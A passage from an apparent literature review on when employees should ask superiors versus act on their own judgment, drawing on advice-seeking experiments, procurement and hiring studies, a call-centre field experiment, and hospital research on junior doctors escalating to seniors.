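The benefit appeared when the task was difficult, but asking about an easy task neither helped nor hurt. People who were asked about a subject they knew little about rated the person asking as less competent. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Does Deciding to Seek Advice Signal Weakness?* notes that asking improved only the adviser's own opinion of the person asking, because it isn't flattering to watch someone consult another person.

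An assistant therefore has less reason to worry about asking an experienced manager which cancellation terms are risky than about asking a manager who has never booked a hotel. But the partner in the brainteaser experiment asked only once, and the participant had just worked on the same puzzle, so answering took almost no effort. A manager may feel less flattered by the fourth question of the morning, or by one already answered in yesterday's email.

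People other than the adviser may also judge the request. In *Seeking Advice in the Workplace*, Rowsey (2022) studied how neutral observers rate a worker who asks for advice, and expected them to divide a fixed amount of credit between the worker and the adviser according to how likely the worker was to have succeeded alone. For example, if observers thought an assistant had a 70% chance of solving a problem without help, they would give the assistant 70% of the credit and the manager who advised them 30%. If Rowsey is right, asking could please the manager but lower the assistant's standing with a director who hears about it later.

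Independent replications of the 2015 result would also be useful, because questions have been raised about data in other papers by Francesca Gino, one of its three authors. After those questions arose, some of Gino's co-authors began collecting information on who gathered and held the data for 138 joint papers. Their project, Many Co-Authors, is not evidence of a problem with the advice experiments. It also can't establish whether there is one because, according to the project, it publishes co-authors' answers without checking them.

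### Expecting people to refuse

People may also hold back because they expect a refusal. In *If you need help, just ask* (2008), Frank Flynn and Vanessa Lake had participants ask strangers on a university campus to lend a phone, fill in a questionnaire or walk them towards the gym. Participants first estimated how many people they would have to approach, and according to Rigoglioso (2008), their estimates were 50% too high. Volunteers raising money for a leukaemia charity made the same error and also underestimated the average donation by $17.

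The paper's summary describes the error differently, saying that people underestimated the likelihood of agreement by as much as 50%. The two figures are not equivalent. If half of all strangers will lend a phone, borrowing three phones takes six requests on average. Someone who expects to need nine has overestimated the number of requests by 50% but underestimated the chance of a yes by only a third.

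Flynn and Lake traced the error to people who need help underestimating how awkward it is for others to refuse. For the same reason, participants wrongly expected a meaningful look or a flyer to work better than a direct question, which is harder to ignore.

Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, repeated the test face to face and by email. In their first study, 45 students each asked ten strangers to complete a questionnaire. In the second, people had already signed up or agreed to fill in a questionnaire for a dollar, and 60 students asked them to edit a document as well, for no extra money.

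| Request | Expected to agree | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, in person | 5.1 of 10 | 7.2 of 10 |
| Questionnaire, by email | 5.5 of 10 | 0.2 of 10 |
| Editing, in person | 4.4 of 7 | 5.4 of 7 |
| Editing, by email | 4.1 of 7 | 2.4 of 7 |

The original result held up in person but reversed by email. The last row is the least certain, because only 44 of the 210 people emailed completed the paid questionnaire and the researchers resampled from those 44. Vanessa Bohns co-wrote the 2008 paper as Vanessa Lake, so this is not an independent replication. The students did not realise how little strangers would trust an unexpected email. A manager already knows who the assistant is, so an assistant's emails should do much better than these.

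Agreeing to help doesn't show that a person welcomed the request. *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, by Zhao and Epley, describes experiments in which people underestimated even how often strangers would agree to vandalise a library book. If people agree mainly because refusing is awkward, a manager may answer every question promptly and still wish the assistant had asked fewer. Zhao and Epley suggest that those who ask also underestimate how much others want to help, in which case more of the questions would be welcome. Flynn and Lake's counts of how often people agreed can't separate these explanations or show whether the answer was worth the interruption.

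The four studies in *Why didn't you just ask?* (2010) found that people in a position to help underestimate how much embarrassment stops others from asking, and so may expect more requests than they get. A manager who keeps an open door and sees nobody may wrongly conclude that the instructions were clear. Flynn told Rigoglioso that open-door policies are basically ineffective unless managers encourage people to use them. A manager could do that by asking the assistant which part of the booking still seems uncertain.

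## Field experiments and firm data on employee discretion

In the Amsterdam experiment, a bad decision cost a manager at most 44 cents, and every message arrived immediately. Government buyers in Punjab, Pakistan, could wait most of a year for approval to pay for a box of pens.

### Buying pens in Punjab

Each government office in Punjab has a procurement officer, who buys what the staff request. For most purchases, the officer gets three quotes, chooses the cheapest, takes delivery, and sends the paperwork to a monitor at the district branch of the Accountant General's office. The supplier gets no money until the monitor approves the payment, and the monitor can demand more documents first. Officers paid very different prices for the same goods. According to VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020), they paid from 3.5 to 115 rupees for pens worth 25.

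*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment with about 600 of these officers in 26 districts. One group got more autonomy, another could earn bonuses for good value, a third got both, and a control group got neither.

The autonomy had two parts. Each officer received 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash, roughly a tenth of the average budget, to spend without prior approval. Auditors could still examine these purchases after the year ended. For the rest of the budget, the government issued a checklist of the documents that monitors could lawfully demand. The bonuses ranged from half a month's salary to two months' salary, and three-quarters of eligible officers received one.

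Bandiera and colleagues compared the prices of about 21,000 purchases of 25 generic goods, such as printer paper, soap and light bulbs, adjusting for the quantity and exact type of each item. They also visited offices at random to check whether officers had described their purchases accurately, and found no misreporting.

Autonomy lowered prices by about 9% with no detectable change in the type or quality of the goods. Bonuses alone lowered prices by 3%, too little to distinguish from chance. The savings from autonomy would have paid to run five schools.

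The highest prices didn't rise when officers had more autonomy, and if anything they fell too. If they had risen, governments might still have wanted strict approval to prevent rare but scandalous overpayments, even if that meant giving up many small savings.

### What a slow approver costs

The effect of autonomy depended on the monitor. Unspent budgets in Punjab lapse at the end of June, so a monitor who leaves a large share of approvals until that month has probably been holding up paperwork. Bandiera and colleagues separated prompt monitors from slow ones by this share in the year before autonomy began.

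| Treatment | Under prompt monitors | Under slow monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No effect on prices | Prices around 15% lower, and up to 20% lower on one estimate |
| Bonuses | Prices about 6% lower | No effect on prices |

Bonuses had little effect when monitors were slow, presumably because officers who wanted a better price could do little to get one. When monitors were prompt, there was less delay for autonomy to remove, so granting it had little effect.

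In Punjab, much of the burden of asking, as counted in the expected-cost rule, depended on who had to answer. Suppose a supplier sells paper for 10,000 rupees in cash and adds 1% for each month of waiting. If the monitor in one district approves the payment in a month, the price rises by 100 rupees. If the monitor in another district takes ten months, it rises by 1,000. A check that prevents an average loss of 300 rupees is therefore worth having in the first district but not in the second, even though the officer, the purchase and the risk of error are the same.

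Late payment explains only part of the saving. Bandiera and colleagues calculated that faster payment of the cash portion alone could account for the whole fall in prices only if suppliers were charging 242% annual interest. Officers with autonomy also spent 16% more time on procurement, and less of it negotiating with monitors. They cared less about whether a supplier could offer credit or help get a purchase approved. The prospect of a slow monitor had evidently influenced officers' choice of suppliers before they submitted any paperwork.

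The approvals also did little to check value for money, which was the government's main concern. Monitors had to establish that officers had followed the rules. Officers told Bandiera and colleagues what would harm their careers, and they named incomplete documents as a severe problem much more often than overpaying. An officer who paid too much for pens could therefore still get approval if the paperwork was in order.

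The comparison between prompt and slow monitors is weaker evidence than the overall 9% saving. Bandiera and colleagues assigned autonomy to officers at random, but each district already had its own monitor, and they hadn't planned the comparison in advance. Districts with slow monitors had similar populations, poverty, health and education to the others, but they might differ in other ways. The experiment also can't show how much of the saving came from the cash and how much from the checklist. This matters because the cash removed the need to ask, while the checklist made asking easier by telling officers beforehand what the monitor could require.

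Bandiera and colleagues explain the results with a model in which either the officer or the monitor may be lazy or corrupt. A monitor with a veto lowers prices only if monitors are sufficiently more likely than officers to serve the public. If both are equally likely to be corrupt, the veto raises prices, because each can demand a share. Bandiera and colleagues suggest checking purchases afterwards instead, since an officer has less reason to bribe someone who can't block the purchase. This would put officers at the fifth degree of initiative on Oncken and Wass's scale, where subordinates act, then report routinely.

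However, the experiment covered standard goods whose prices are easy to compare, and officers who had taken the job under the old rules. Giving officers more freedom permanently might attract people who want to abuse it. It might also attract better monitors, because monitors would have fewer chances to extract bribes.

### Which factories to inspect

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomised field experiment with an environmental regulator in India that had discretion over which industrial plants to inspect. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants but had to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more than the others.

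The regulator targeted its own inspections. Half the plants received fewer than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. If ten plants out of 100 are extreme polluters, ten random visits will reach one of them on average, and a regulator with even a rough idea of where to look should do better. In an earlier version of the paper (2014), Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection in the experimental group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one, because random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters.

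Duflo and colleagues then used a model to simulate the same number of inspections with the plants chosen differently. Inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as random ones. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the weak effect of the extra visits comes directly from the experiment. The regulator did this with poor information about plants' pollution, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

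### Overruling a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied managers whose use of discretion seems to have done harm. Their data came from 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was a serious problem because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first few weeks were paid training.

The firms introduced an online test of skills and personality that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The test's maker had based the ratings on how earlier workers with similar answers had performed. Managers could see the ratings and were encouraged to use them, but could still hire whoever they wanted. Workers hired after a location introduced the test stayed just over 25% longer.

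Hoffman and colleagues measured how often each manager overruled the test. Suppose three green applicants, two yellow and one red apply for one job. A manager who hires a yellow applicant passes over three better-rated people. Hiring the red applicant would pass over five, the maximum, so the manager's exception rate is 3/5, or 60%. The average rate across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants was 22%.

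Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if managers overruled it only when they knew something it had missed. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above the average hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who chose from similar applicants. Locations with many exceptions also gained less from the test. It lengthened workers' stays by just over 25% at an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a rate one standard deviation higher.

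Hoffman and colleagues found more direct evidence in applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, but this difference was too imprecise to be reliable.

The study did not randomly assign discretion to managers, so other explanations are possible. The most troublesome is that a manager might have hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down. The data did not include job offers, so Hoffman and colleagues could not check this directly. But the result held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely. Managers might also have chosen people who would leave sooner but work faster. Output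 per hour, available for about a quarter of workers, showed no sign of this.

### Discretion compared with what?

These results seem to conflict, but each study compared discretion with a different alternative.

| Study | Who used discretion | Alternative | Result of discretion | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandiera and colleagues | Procurement officers | Approval by a monitor who might delay | Prices about 9% lower | Yes for officers, no for monitors |
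| Duflo and colleagues | Environmental regulator | Random inspections | Three times the reduction in pollution | Yes for the extra inspections, but the result comes from a model |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Hiring managers | Following a test based on past performance | Workers left sooner | No |

These studies compared discretion with different alternatives. The regulator only had to do better than a lottery, which it could do even with poor information. The hiring managers had to improve on a test that already predicted how long people would stay, and they might well have beaten a lottery too. The procurement officers didn't have to be especially honest or skilled to do better without a monitor who delayed payment and rarely improved the purchase. So evidence that people's judgment is worse than a good test is no reason to make them ask a slow or badly informed boss.

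Feedback may also matter. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A procurement officer, by contrast, sees competing quotes before buying, and a regulator learns what each inspection found. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could give managers more feedback about their hires, tie pay more closely to results, or limit exceptions, especially for managers who make many. They warn that strict limits could demoralise managers and silence those with useful knowledge.

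It is hard to predict how these findings would change in more complex work. A manager's impressions from an interview may be more useful for hiring an engineer than a data-entry clerk. But complexity also makes bad decisions harder to detect. It takes little expertise to see that an officer paid 115 rupees for a 25-rupee pen, but an inflated price for custom software could easily go unnoticed.

### Sales agents who asked too little

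In Punjab, officers had to ask even when the answer did little good. Sales agents at an American call centre, by contrast, could ask colleagues for advice but often didn't, although the advice would have increased their sales.

The company sold television, phone and internet services. It assigned calls at random to the agents in each division, so large differences in sales were due more to the agents than to the customers. An agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th percentile. Agents attributed the top sellers' success largely to knowledge, such as when to suggest a product or how to answer an objection.

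In an experiment reported in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) paired 653 agents with partners for four weeks. They randomly assigned sales managers to four groups, and each agent joined their manager's group.

- In the meetings group, agents wrote about their recent sales difficulties, asked their partner for advice and wrote down the answer. Pairs who handed in their worksheets could have a free lunch together.
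- In the incentives group, pairs competed for prizes worth about $50 by increasing their joint sales.
- A third group had both the meetings and the prizes.
- A control group had partners but no meetings or prizes.

During the four weeks, revenue per call rose by 24% in the meetings group and 13% in the incentives group, relative to the control group. Adding prizes to the meetings made little difference. Twenty weeks after the experiment ended, both groups that had held meetings were still selling 18% to 21% more than agents who had received neither treatment, while the incentives group was back to normal. The published version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* gives a more cautious estimate of the average gain from meetings, at more than 15%.

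The lasting gains suggest that agents in the meetings learned something, while those competing for prizes just worked harder for a month. The worksheets support this explanation. Between 72% and 82% contained specific sales knowledge, such as how to handle a customer's credit check, while others offered only encouragement, such as "be confident". Weaker agents gained most when paired with a strong seller. They also gained somewhat when paired with another weak seller, so some of the benefit may have come from thinking about their own calls or from greater effort.

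The experiment also helps explain why agents had not asked before. Agents in the incentives group could talk freely and had a financial reason to share what they knew, but this produced no lasting gain, so good sellers' unwillingness to help was probably not the main obstacle. Agents also said they knew who the best sellers were and believed their help would be valuable. One agent said an "intimidation factor" had stopped her from asking colleagues, and that the meetings gave her an excuse to approach one of the company's best sellers. As in the laboratory experiments on requests for help, agents seem to have avoided asking questions that their colleagues would willingly have answered.

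Answering took little away from the helpers' own work. Strong sellers' revenue per call did not fall when they had weak partners, and the meetings raised total revenue as well as revenue per call. This is better evidence that agents had been asking too little than a count of questions would be, because Sandvik and colleagues measured the benefit of asking and much of the downside. But conditions were favourable, because agents had free time between calls and the scheduled meetings did not interrupt other work. Agents also consulted colleagues rather than a manager about how to sell, and a manager with twenty subordinates might find similar conversations much more of a burden.

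The company's sales leaders had expected joint incentives to persuade agents to share knowledge. After seeing the results, the company added a process much like the meetings to its training for new employees.

### Cheaper information and cheaper communication

Organisations can also change how much employees ask by changing the technology they use. A century ago, ambassadors could hardly consult their government in time, so they had wide powers to decide alone. Today they can telephone, so they decide much less themselves. Nurses, by contrast, can now look up information that once only doctors knew, and they treat many patients without consulting a doctor.

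In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) tested the prediction of Garicano's model that easier access to information moves decisions down a hierarchy, while easier communication moves them up. They used data on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In telephone interviews, plant managers said how much they could invest without approval from headquarters and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. A separate survey recorded the technology each firm used.

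Bloom and colleagues measured how easily plant managers could get information by whether their firm had software that gives them current data on orders, stock, finance and staff. They measured ease of communication by whether the firm had an intranet connecting its sites. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with the software and less in firms with an intranet.

Production workers showed a similar but less certain pattern. They had more control over the pace and allocation of their work in firms that used computer-assisted design and manufacturing. They had less control in firms with intranets, but that difference could be due to chance.

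Because firms chose their own technology, their choices could reflect how much autonomy they already gave plant managers. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for outside influences on adoption. SAP, the leading supplier of the software for plant managers, is based in Walldorf, Germany, and firms closer to the town were more likely to have such software. Their plant managers also had more autonomy, as the theory predicts. A similar comparison, based on differences in telecommunications prices between countries, supported the result for intranets. These comparisons strengthen the causal explanation, but they are weaker evidence than random assignment would provide, because distance from Walldorf could affect firms in other ways.

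The opposite effects of the two technologies also count against two rival explanations. If computers mainly helped plants coordinate with each other, both the software and the intranets should have let headquarters leave more decisions to plant managers, and if they mainly gave headquarters a better view of each plant, both should have reduced plant managers' autonomy.

The differences were modest. The software was associated with an increase of about 0.19 standard deviations on a combined scale of plant managers' autonomy, and an intranet with a decrease of about the same size. A firm that installed both might therefore see almost no overall change. Counting computers would hide both effects, and Bloom and colleagues found no clear relationship between computers per worker and autonomy.

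## Hospital studies of when junior doctors call their seniors

Bloom and colleagues could measure how much plant managers decided alone, but not whether headquarters would have decided better. Hospital researchers can get closer to an answer. A junior doctor on a night shift can usually phone a senior, and a bad decision can kill a patient. Researchers can list in advance the events a senior should hear about, count how many led to a call, and record whether the call changed the treatment.

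In American hospitals, a resident is a qualified doctor training in a specialty, and an intern is a first-year resident. The attending is the senior doctor responsible for the patient and is the resident's principal.

An earlier study, *Patterns of communication breakdowns resulting in injury* (Greenberg and colleagues, 2007), reviewed 444 surgical malpractice claims and found 60 in which a communication breakdown had harmed a patient. According to MDedge's *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication*, confusion about who was responsible for communicating contributed to 58% of the breakdowns. Such claims leave out cases in which a junior doctor didn't call and no harm followed, as well as calls that weren't needed.

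### Eighty critical events

ElBardissi and colleagues (2009), in *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services*, started from events instead of injuries. They picked surgical teams at random in four teaching hospitals and asked the residents whether any event on a fixed list had happened, such as a cardiac arrest or a transfer into intensive care, and whether they had discussed it with the senior surgeon.

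Residents described 80 events and had not told the senior surgeon about 26 of them. They thought 61 of the 80 could be handled safely without contacting the surgeon. But the senior surgeon changed the treatment in 18 of the 54 cases they did discuss.

If residents thought contact was necessary in only 19 events, at least 35 of the 54 discussions concerned events where they saw no need for it. Habit or local custom must have prompted many of those calls. If residents had called senior surgeons only when they saw a need, about 12 of the 18 changes in treatment would not have happened, assuming the changes were spread evenly across the discussions.

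But the totals don't prove that residents judged badly. All 18 changes could have fallen among the 19 events that residents considered serious enough for a call, although that would require nearly perfect judgment. The residents were also answering a question about safety, and a resident can be right that a patient is safe and still choose a treatment that the surgeon would change.

ElBardissi and colleagues did not report whether patients did better after a surgeon changed a resident's plan, and two surgeons might change the same plan in opposite directions, so a change doesn't prove that the outcome was better. The changes are stronger evidence of what the surgeons wanted. In a third of the discussions, the surgeon wanted something different from what the resident had planned, which is a good reason for surgeons to want to know the plan.

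By the expected-cost rule, a one-in-three chance of changing the treatment justifies a good deal of interruption. A call that takes five minutes of a surgeon's time is worth making if the average change is worth more than fifteen minutes of that time. At the same rate, calls about the 26 unreported events would have changed treatment in about nine cases. The number may be lower, because residents probably didn't report the events that worried them least.

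Residents said that every senior surgeon they contacted was receptive, but they may have avoided contacting less welcoming ones.

Another limit on questions is that residents can only ask about what they have noticed, while a surgeon at the bedside can see what they missed. Senior surgeons visited randomly chosen patients on only 42% of weekend days, but when they did visit, they changed the resident's plan 46% of the time. Residents also did not discuss 16% of patients with a senior at weekends. That proportion varied greatly between surgical services, which suggests that both local custom and residents' own judgment influenced whether they discussed a patient.

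### Events that require a call

The chiefs of surgery at the four hospitals responded by agreeing on a list of escalation triggers, which residents carried on a pocket card. CRICO, the hospitals' malpractice insurer, had brought the chiefs together. As MDedge reported them, some triggers leave more to the resident's judgment than others.

| Kind of trigger | Examples | What the resident has to judge |
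|---|---|---|
| Change of place | Admission, discharge, transfer into or out of intensive care | Nothing |
| Emergency | Cardiac arrest, unplanned insertion of a breathing tube | Almost nothing |
| Complication | Significant neurological change, major wound complication | Whether the problem is significant or major |
| Mistake | Medication error that needs treatment | Whether it needs treatment |
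| Own concern | The trainee is worried | Whether they are worried |
| Someone else's concern | A nurse or another doctor asks the trainee to call | Nothing |

The last two rows cover events that nobody thought to list. An uneasy trainee can call without first identifying the problem. If the trainee is wrongly confident, a nurse can still insist on a call. CRICO summed up the main message to residents as "if you have to check the card, call the attending".

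The University of Pennsylvania's hospitals have a similar list in their *housestaff escalation protocol*. It includes a trainee's concern that a situation is more complicated than they can manage. That wording may discourage some calls, because it is easier to admit to being worried than to being unable to manage.

A trainee's concern is also a poor safeguard when the trainee doesn't know what to be concerned about. For *Overextending* (2022), Kshetrapal, Teunissen and Eppich interviewed 17 trainees in Chicago about working beyond their known abilities. Trainees asked themselves whether they could do the task, had to do it, wanted to do it and could do it safely. Only the more advanced ones also asked whether they were missing something. One surgical trainee, who had failed to report that a patient's drain had come out, recalled an angry call from a chief resident, who said an intern should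 "tell everyone everything". An explicit trigger for a lost drain would have protected the patient even if the intern didn't know it mattered.

Arriaga, Elbardissi and colleagues (2011), in *A policy-based intervention for the reduction of communication breakdowns*, found that after the hospitals adopted the new policies, residents failed to report 1 of 47 critical events (2%), compared with 26 of 80 (33%) before. The proportion of weekend patients whom no senior surgeon had visited for more than 24 hours also fell, from 61% to 33%.

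The drop from 33% to 2% is too large to be due to chance, but there was no comparison group of hospitals without the policies. Something else that changed between the two audits, such as the residents themselves, might explain it. Residents also knew by the second audit that their chiefs expected them to call, so some may have reported calls they hadn't made or left out events they hadn't passed on.

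Even if the policies caused all of the improvement, the card may not have been the reason, because the departments also taught residents the policies and sent periodic reminders. An editorial published with the results emphasised the value of simply setting clear expectations. Michael Zinner, one of the chiefs, similarly explained in CRICO's *July Safety Salute* that both residents and seniors learn from the card that communication is welcome and expected.

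Residents might fail to call because they see no need or because they don't feel entitled to disturb a senior. Caprice Greenberg, who presented the results to other surgeons, thought both reasons applied. A list of triggers helps in both cases, because residents no longer have to judge whether a call is needed and they have an excuse to make it, much as the scheduled meetings gave sales agents an excuse to approach a top seller. If a resident calls at 3 a.m. because the rule requires it when a patient moves to intensive care, the senior can't tell from the call how confident the resident feels.

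### The burden of more calls

Raising the share of critical events reported from 67% to 98% means about 31 more calls for every 100 events. That seems a modest burden if the events are as serious as a cardiac arrest. The full list also covers routine admissions and discharges, which are far more common. Arriaga and colleagues did not report how many extra calls seniors received in total or how much sleep they lost. They found that contact led seniors to change treatment in a third of cases, the same proportion as before. If most of the additional calls had been needless, that proportion should have fallen.

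*Optimizing Inter-Professional Communications in Surgery* (2015) cites research in which general surgery residents were themselves paged as often as every 6 to 12 minutes at busy times. Up to half of the pages interrupted patient care. Researchers judged that 34% of pages needed a response within an hour and changed the patient's care.

So about one contact in three changed care, both when residents contacted seniors and when residents were paged, yet researchers concluded that residents contacted seniors too little and received too many unnecessary pages. The share of contacts that change care therefore can't show by itself whether people ask too much. That also depends on how valuable a useful answer is and how often the same person has to stop work to give one. In hospitals, the interruption may harm another patient. One study of ward nurses associated each interruption while they gave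 medicines or carried out procedures with 13% more clinical errors.

Calling for help more often doesn't necessarily save more patients. Many hospitals combine measurements such as pulse and blood pressure into an early warning score and tell staff to get help when the score is high enough. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (2026), an overview of earlier reviews, reports that before-and-after studies found changes in how staff escalated problems, but randomised studies did not show a clear fall in unplanned admissions to intensive care. The evidence on deaths was mixed, and the more favourable results came mostly from non-randomised studies.

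One reason may be that a call helps only if the person who receives it acts. *Failure to Rescue After Surgery for Pancreatic Cancer* (2025) reviewed research on patients who died after complications and found only eight studies that examined communication. In one, staff noticed that patients were deteriorating and reported it, but nobody acted promptly.

### Protecting credibility

The surgical studies counted missing calls but collected little information about what residents were thinking. For *Preserving Professional Credibility*, Kennedy and colleagues (2009) spent 216 hours watching teams on internal medicine wards and in emergency departments at three Canadian teaching hospitals, and interviewed team members briefly afterwards. They then held 36 longer interviews, using videotaped scenes to bring out influences that people rarely put into words. The 124 participants included senior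 doctors, residents, medical students and nurses.

When deciding whether to call a senior, trainees considered how important the clinical question was and whether it fell within their role. They also considered their own skill and desire for independence, whether the senior was available and approachable, and whether the senior would be evaluating them. They believed that frequent or inappropriate requests would damage their credibility, so they made requests in ways that protected it.

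Some of these tactics also help the senior. Trainees made a plan before asking, which turns an open question into the kind of recommendation Oncken and Wass wanted. They saved requests for a good moment, which can spare a senior several interruptions but is dangerous if the patient is getting worse. They argued that the request was important. A trainee who expects a senior to resent minor questions has a reason to exaggerate, which makes it harder for the senior to tell which requests are urgent. Trainees also chose whom to ask, and the most approachable person may not know the answer.

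A companion study, *'It's a Cultural Expectation...' The Pressure on Medical Trainees to Work Independently* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2009), described trainees as reluctant to ask for help unless they believed it was absolutely necessary. Absolute necessity is a much stricter test than the expected-cost rule, and it may help explain why the Harvard residents considered so few calls necessary.

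The trainees' fears may be exaggerated, since people who asked for advice came across well in Brooks and colleagues' experiment. But a senior who answers a resident's questions may later write that resident's reference. Kennedy and colleagues recorded trainees' beliefs about their credibility, so their results don't show how much respect a trainee actually loses by asking.

Recent interviews suggest that the fear persists. Galema, Wietasch and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Junior Residents’ Barriers in Mobilizing Social Capital and Their Coping*, spoke to 29 junior residents in the Netherlands. Doctors there usually work for several years before they get a place in specialty training. Supervisors judge them during those years, and residents worried that asking for help might harm their careers. Many turned to nurses or other residents when they felt uncomfortable approaching a supervisor.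 One resident said that she could no longer handle a case but later thought she hadn't been clear enough, a problem that a study counting only requests would have missed.

Local culture can make asking easier. In *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals* (2026), a study in England, junior doctors said they were reluctant to challenge senior decisions, but one doctor praised an intensive care ward where colleagues felt able to raise concerns. These accounts come from small groups of volunteers, so they can't show how common the reluctance is or how many patients it harms.

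### How the answer affects the next question

A senior's reaction to one question influences whether the junior asks another. Sturman, Jorm and Parker (2020), in *With a grain of salt?*, held five focus groups with 16 Australian doctors training in general practice. These trainees see patients alone and can call in a supervisor during a consultation. At first they asked constantly, often about local services and computer systems. By the second month they asked much less, usually for a second opinion.

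Before asking a supervisor, the junior doctors typically searched the patient's records or looked online, and sometimes asked a nurse. If that failed, they decided whether the question could wait until lunch. Some waited in the corridor to catch a supervisor between patients, perhaps giving up their own time to save the supervisor's. Others carried on with the consultation while they waited for help, and risked having to reverse their plans in front of the patient.

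Supervisors could discourage questions without meaning to. One trainee wanted a supervisor to examine a patient's abdomen. The supervisor asked what the trainee thought should happen, and agreed when the trainee said the patient should go to hospital. The trainee took this as a hint that the question had been unnecessary. Other trainees thought such replies built their confidence. In one case, a supervisor asked whether the patient was going to die that day. The trainee realised that the answer was no and that it was safe to try a treatment and see the patient again in a week or two, and learned a rule to use with later patients.

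Trainees avoided supervisors who had given poor advice or made them look incompetent in front of a patient. They also chose supervisors with a similar attitude to risk. That may make asking more comfortable, but a cautious trainee who consults only cautious supervisors will rarely hear a good argument for keeping a patient at home.

Trainees who asked for advice sometimes disagreed with it. Several admitted ignoring advice they considered wrong, and some hid this from the supervisor. Others followed advice to keep a patient at home despite their doubts, then had to track the patient down after hours when test results showed that the patient urgently needed admission. A supervisor who hears no objection may wrongly assume that the trainee agrees.

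Trainees also learn by watching how seniors treat other people. For *Barriers and Facilitators to Surgical Trainee Psychological Safety*, Chen, Pradarelli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 surgical trainees from nine US programmes. One trainee decided whether it was safe to ask questions by watching how senior surgeons treated the chief resident. Another felt less safe asking questions because seniors rarely asked them any, so they had little experience of answering wrongly and finding that it was all right. Seniors who stop quizzing trainees to be kind may therefore get fewer questions from them.

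### Closer supervision without clearly fewer errors

If junior doctors ask too little, a hospital could have a senior present so that they don't have to ask. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) reports a nine-month randomised trial of this on the general medical wards of a large teaching hospital. Under closer supervision, the senior joined the team's morning rounds on patients the team already knew. Under standard supervision, the team made its plans alone and discussed them with the senior later that day. Each of the 22 senior doctors worked under both arrangements, in random order.

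| Measure | Standard supervision | Closer supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| Time spent discussing known patients on rounds | 202 minutes | 202 minutes |
| Time interns spent speaking | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| More senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |

The error rate was 15% lower under closer supervision, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.21). The trial therefore did not show that closer supervision prevents errors, but it doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. The changes in how much interns spoke and how autonomous they felt were too large to dismiss as chance.

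All of the senior doctors rated the quality of care highly when they joined rounds, compared with 80% when they didn't. They may have noticed improvements that the error count missed, or they may have overrated their own contribution.

Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that subordinates will do less when a well-informed boss is likely to overrule them, and the quieter interns fit that prediction. But an intern who spoke less might have thought and prepared just as carefully and let the senior do the talking.

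Finn and colleagues compared two levels of supervision, which may explain why their trial seems to conflict with the surgical results, in which contact with a senior often changed the treatment. Seniors directly supervised the care of new patients in both groups. Finn and Christiana Iyasere explained in *Is More Supervision of Medical Residents Always Better for Patient Care?* (2018) that seniors in the standard group still saw every patient every day, checked the test results and reviewed the team's plans. By contrast, a Harvard surgeon whose resident didn't call might not have known about a crisis at all, and one weekend patient in five had gone at least two days without a visit from a senior.

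The two sets of results therefore concern different decisions. The surgical triggers ensured that a senior heard about a serious event soon after it happened. The trial varied whether a senior was present while the team made routine plans, which the senior would see by the evening anyway. A hospital could reasonably require an immediate call for listed events and let residents plan everything else alone, with a review the same day. A daily review also spares trainees the worry that asking for help will hurt their credibility, because the senior comes whether or not they ask.

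Arriaga and colleagues also measured a different outcome from Finn and colleagues, counting calls rather than errors. A randomised trial of the trigger card that counted errors might be just as inconclusive. The supervision trial also took place in one medical department of one hospital, where seniors may have been easier to find than surgeons who spend much of the day operating.

Thomas (2026), in *Learning Out of Hours*, reviewed research on evening, night and weekend work and favoured a similar balance, in which juniors make the first assessment and can easily reach a senior. Thomas treats knowing when to call as part of clinical judgment, so a more confident trainee should not necessarily call less. In one study Thomas cites, seven newly qualified British doctors were unsure at first when to escalate a problem but felt better prepared after three to six months. Much of this research relies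 on trainees' reports of their own confidence, and confidence may grow faster than judgment.

These arrangements all assume a senior will be available. *Deus Ex Machina* (2025), an ethnographic study of respiratory care, describes a consultant who ruled out a form of breathing support for a very ill patient. That night, the family pressed for treatment, and a junior doctor with no senior support started it anyway. The next morning, the consultant criticised the decision in front of colleagues but offered no alternative for the nights. The following night, the junior increased the support, explaining, "I'd rather be criticised for doing something than for doing nothing." The patient died the next morning.

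## Surveys of autonomy, unclear roles and initiative at work

While hospital researchers usually study a few wards at a time, survey researchers have asked hundreds of thousands of employees in ordinary jobs how much freedom they have and how clear their duties are. They then compared the answers with how well the employees work. These surveys rarely record whether an employee asked or used their own judgment in a particular case, but they show whether people with more freedom or clearer duties tend to perform better.

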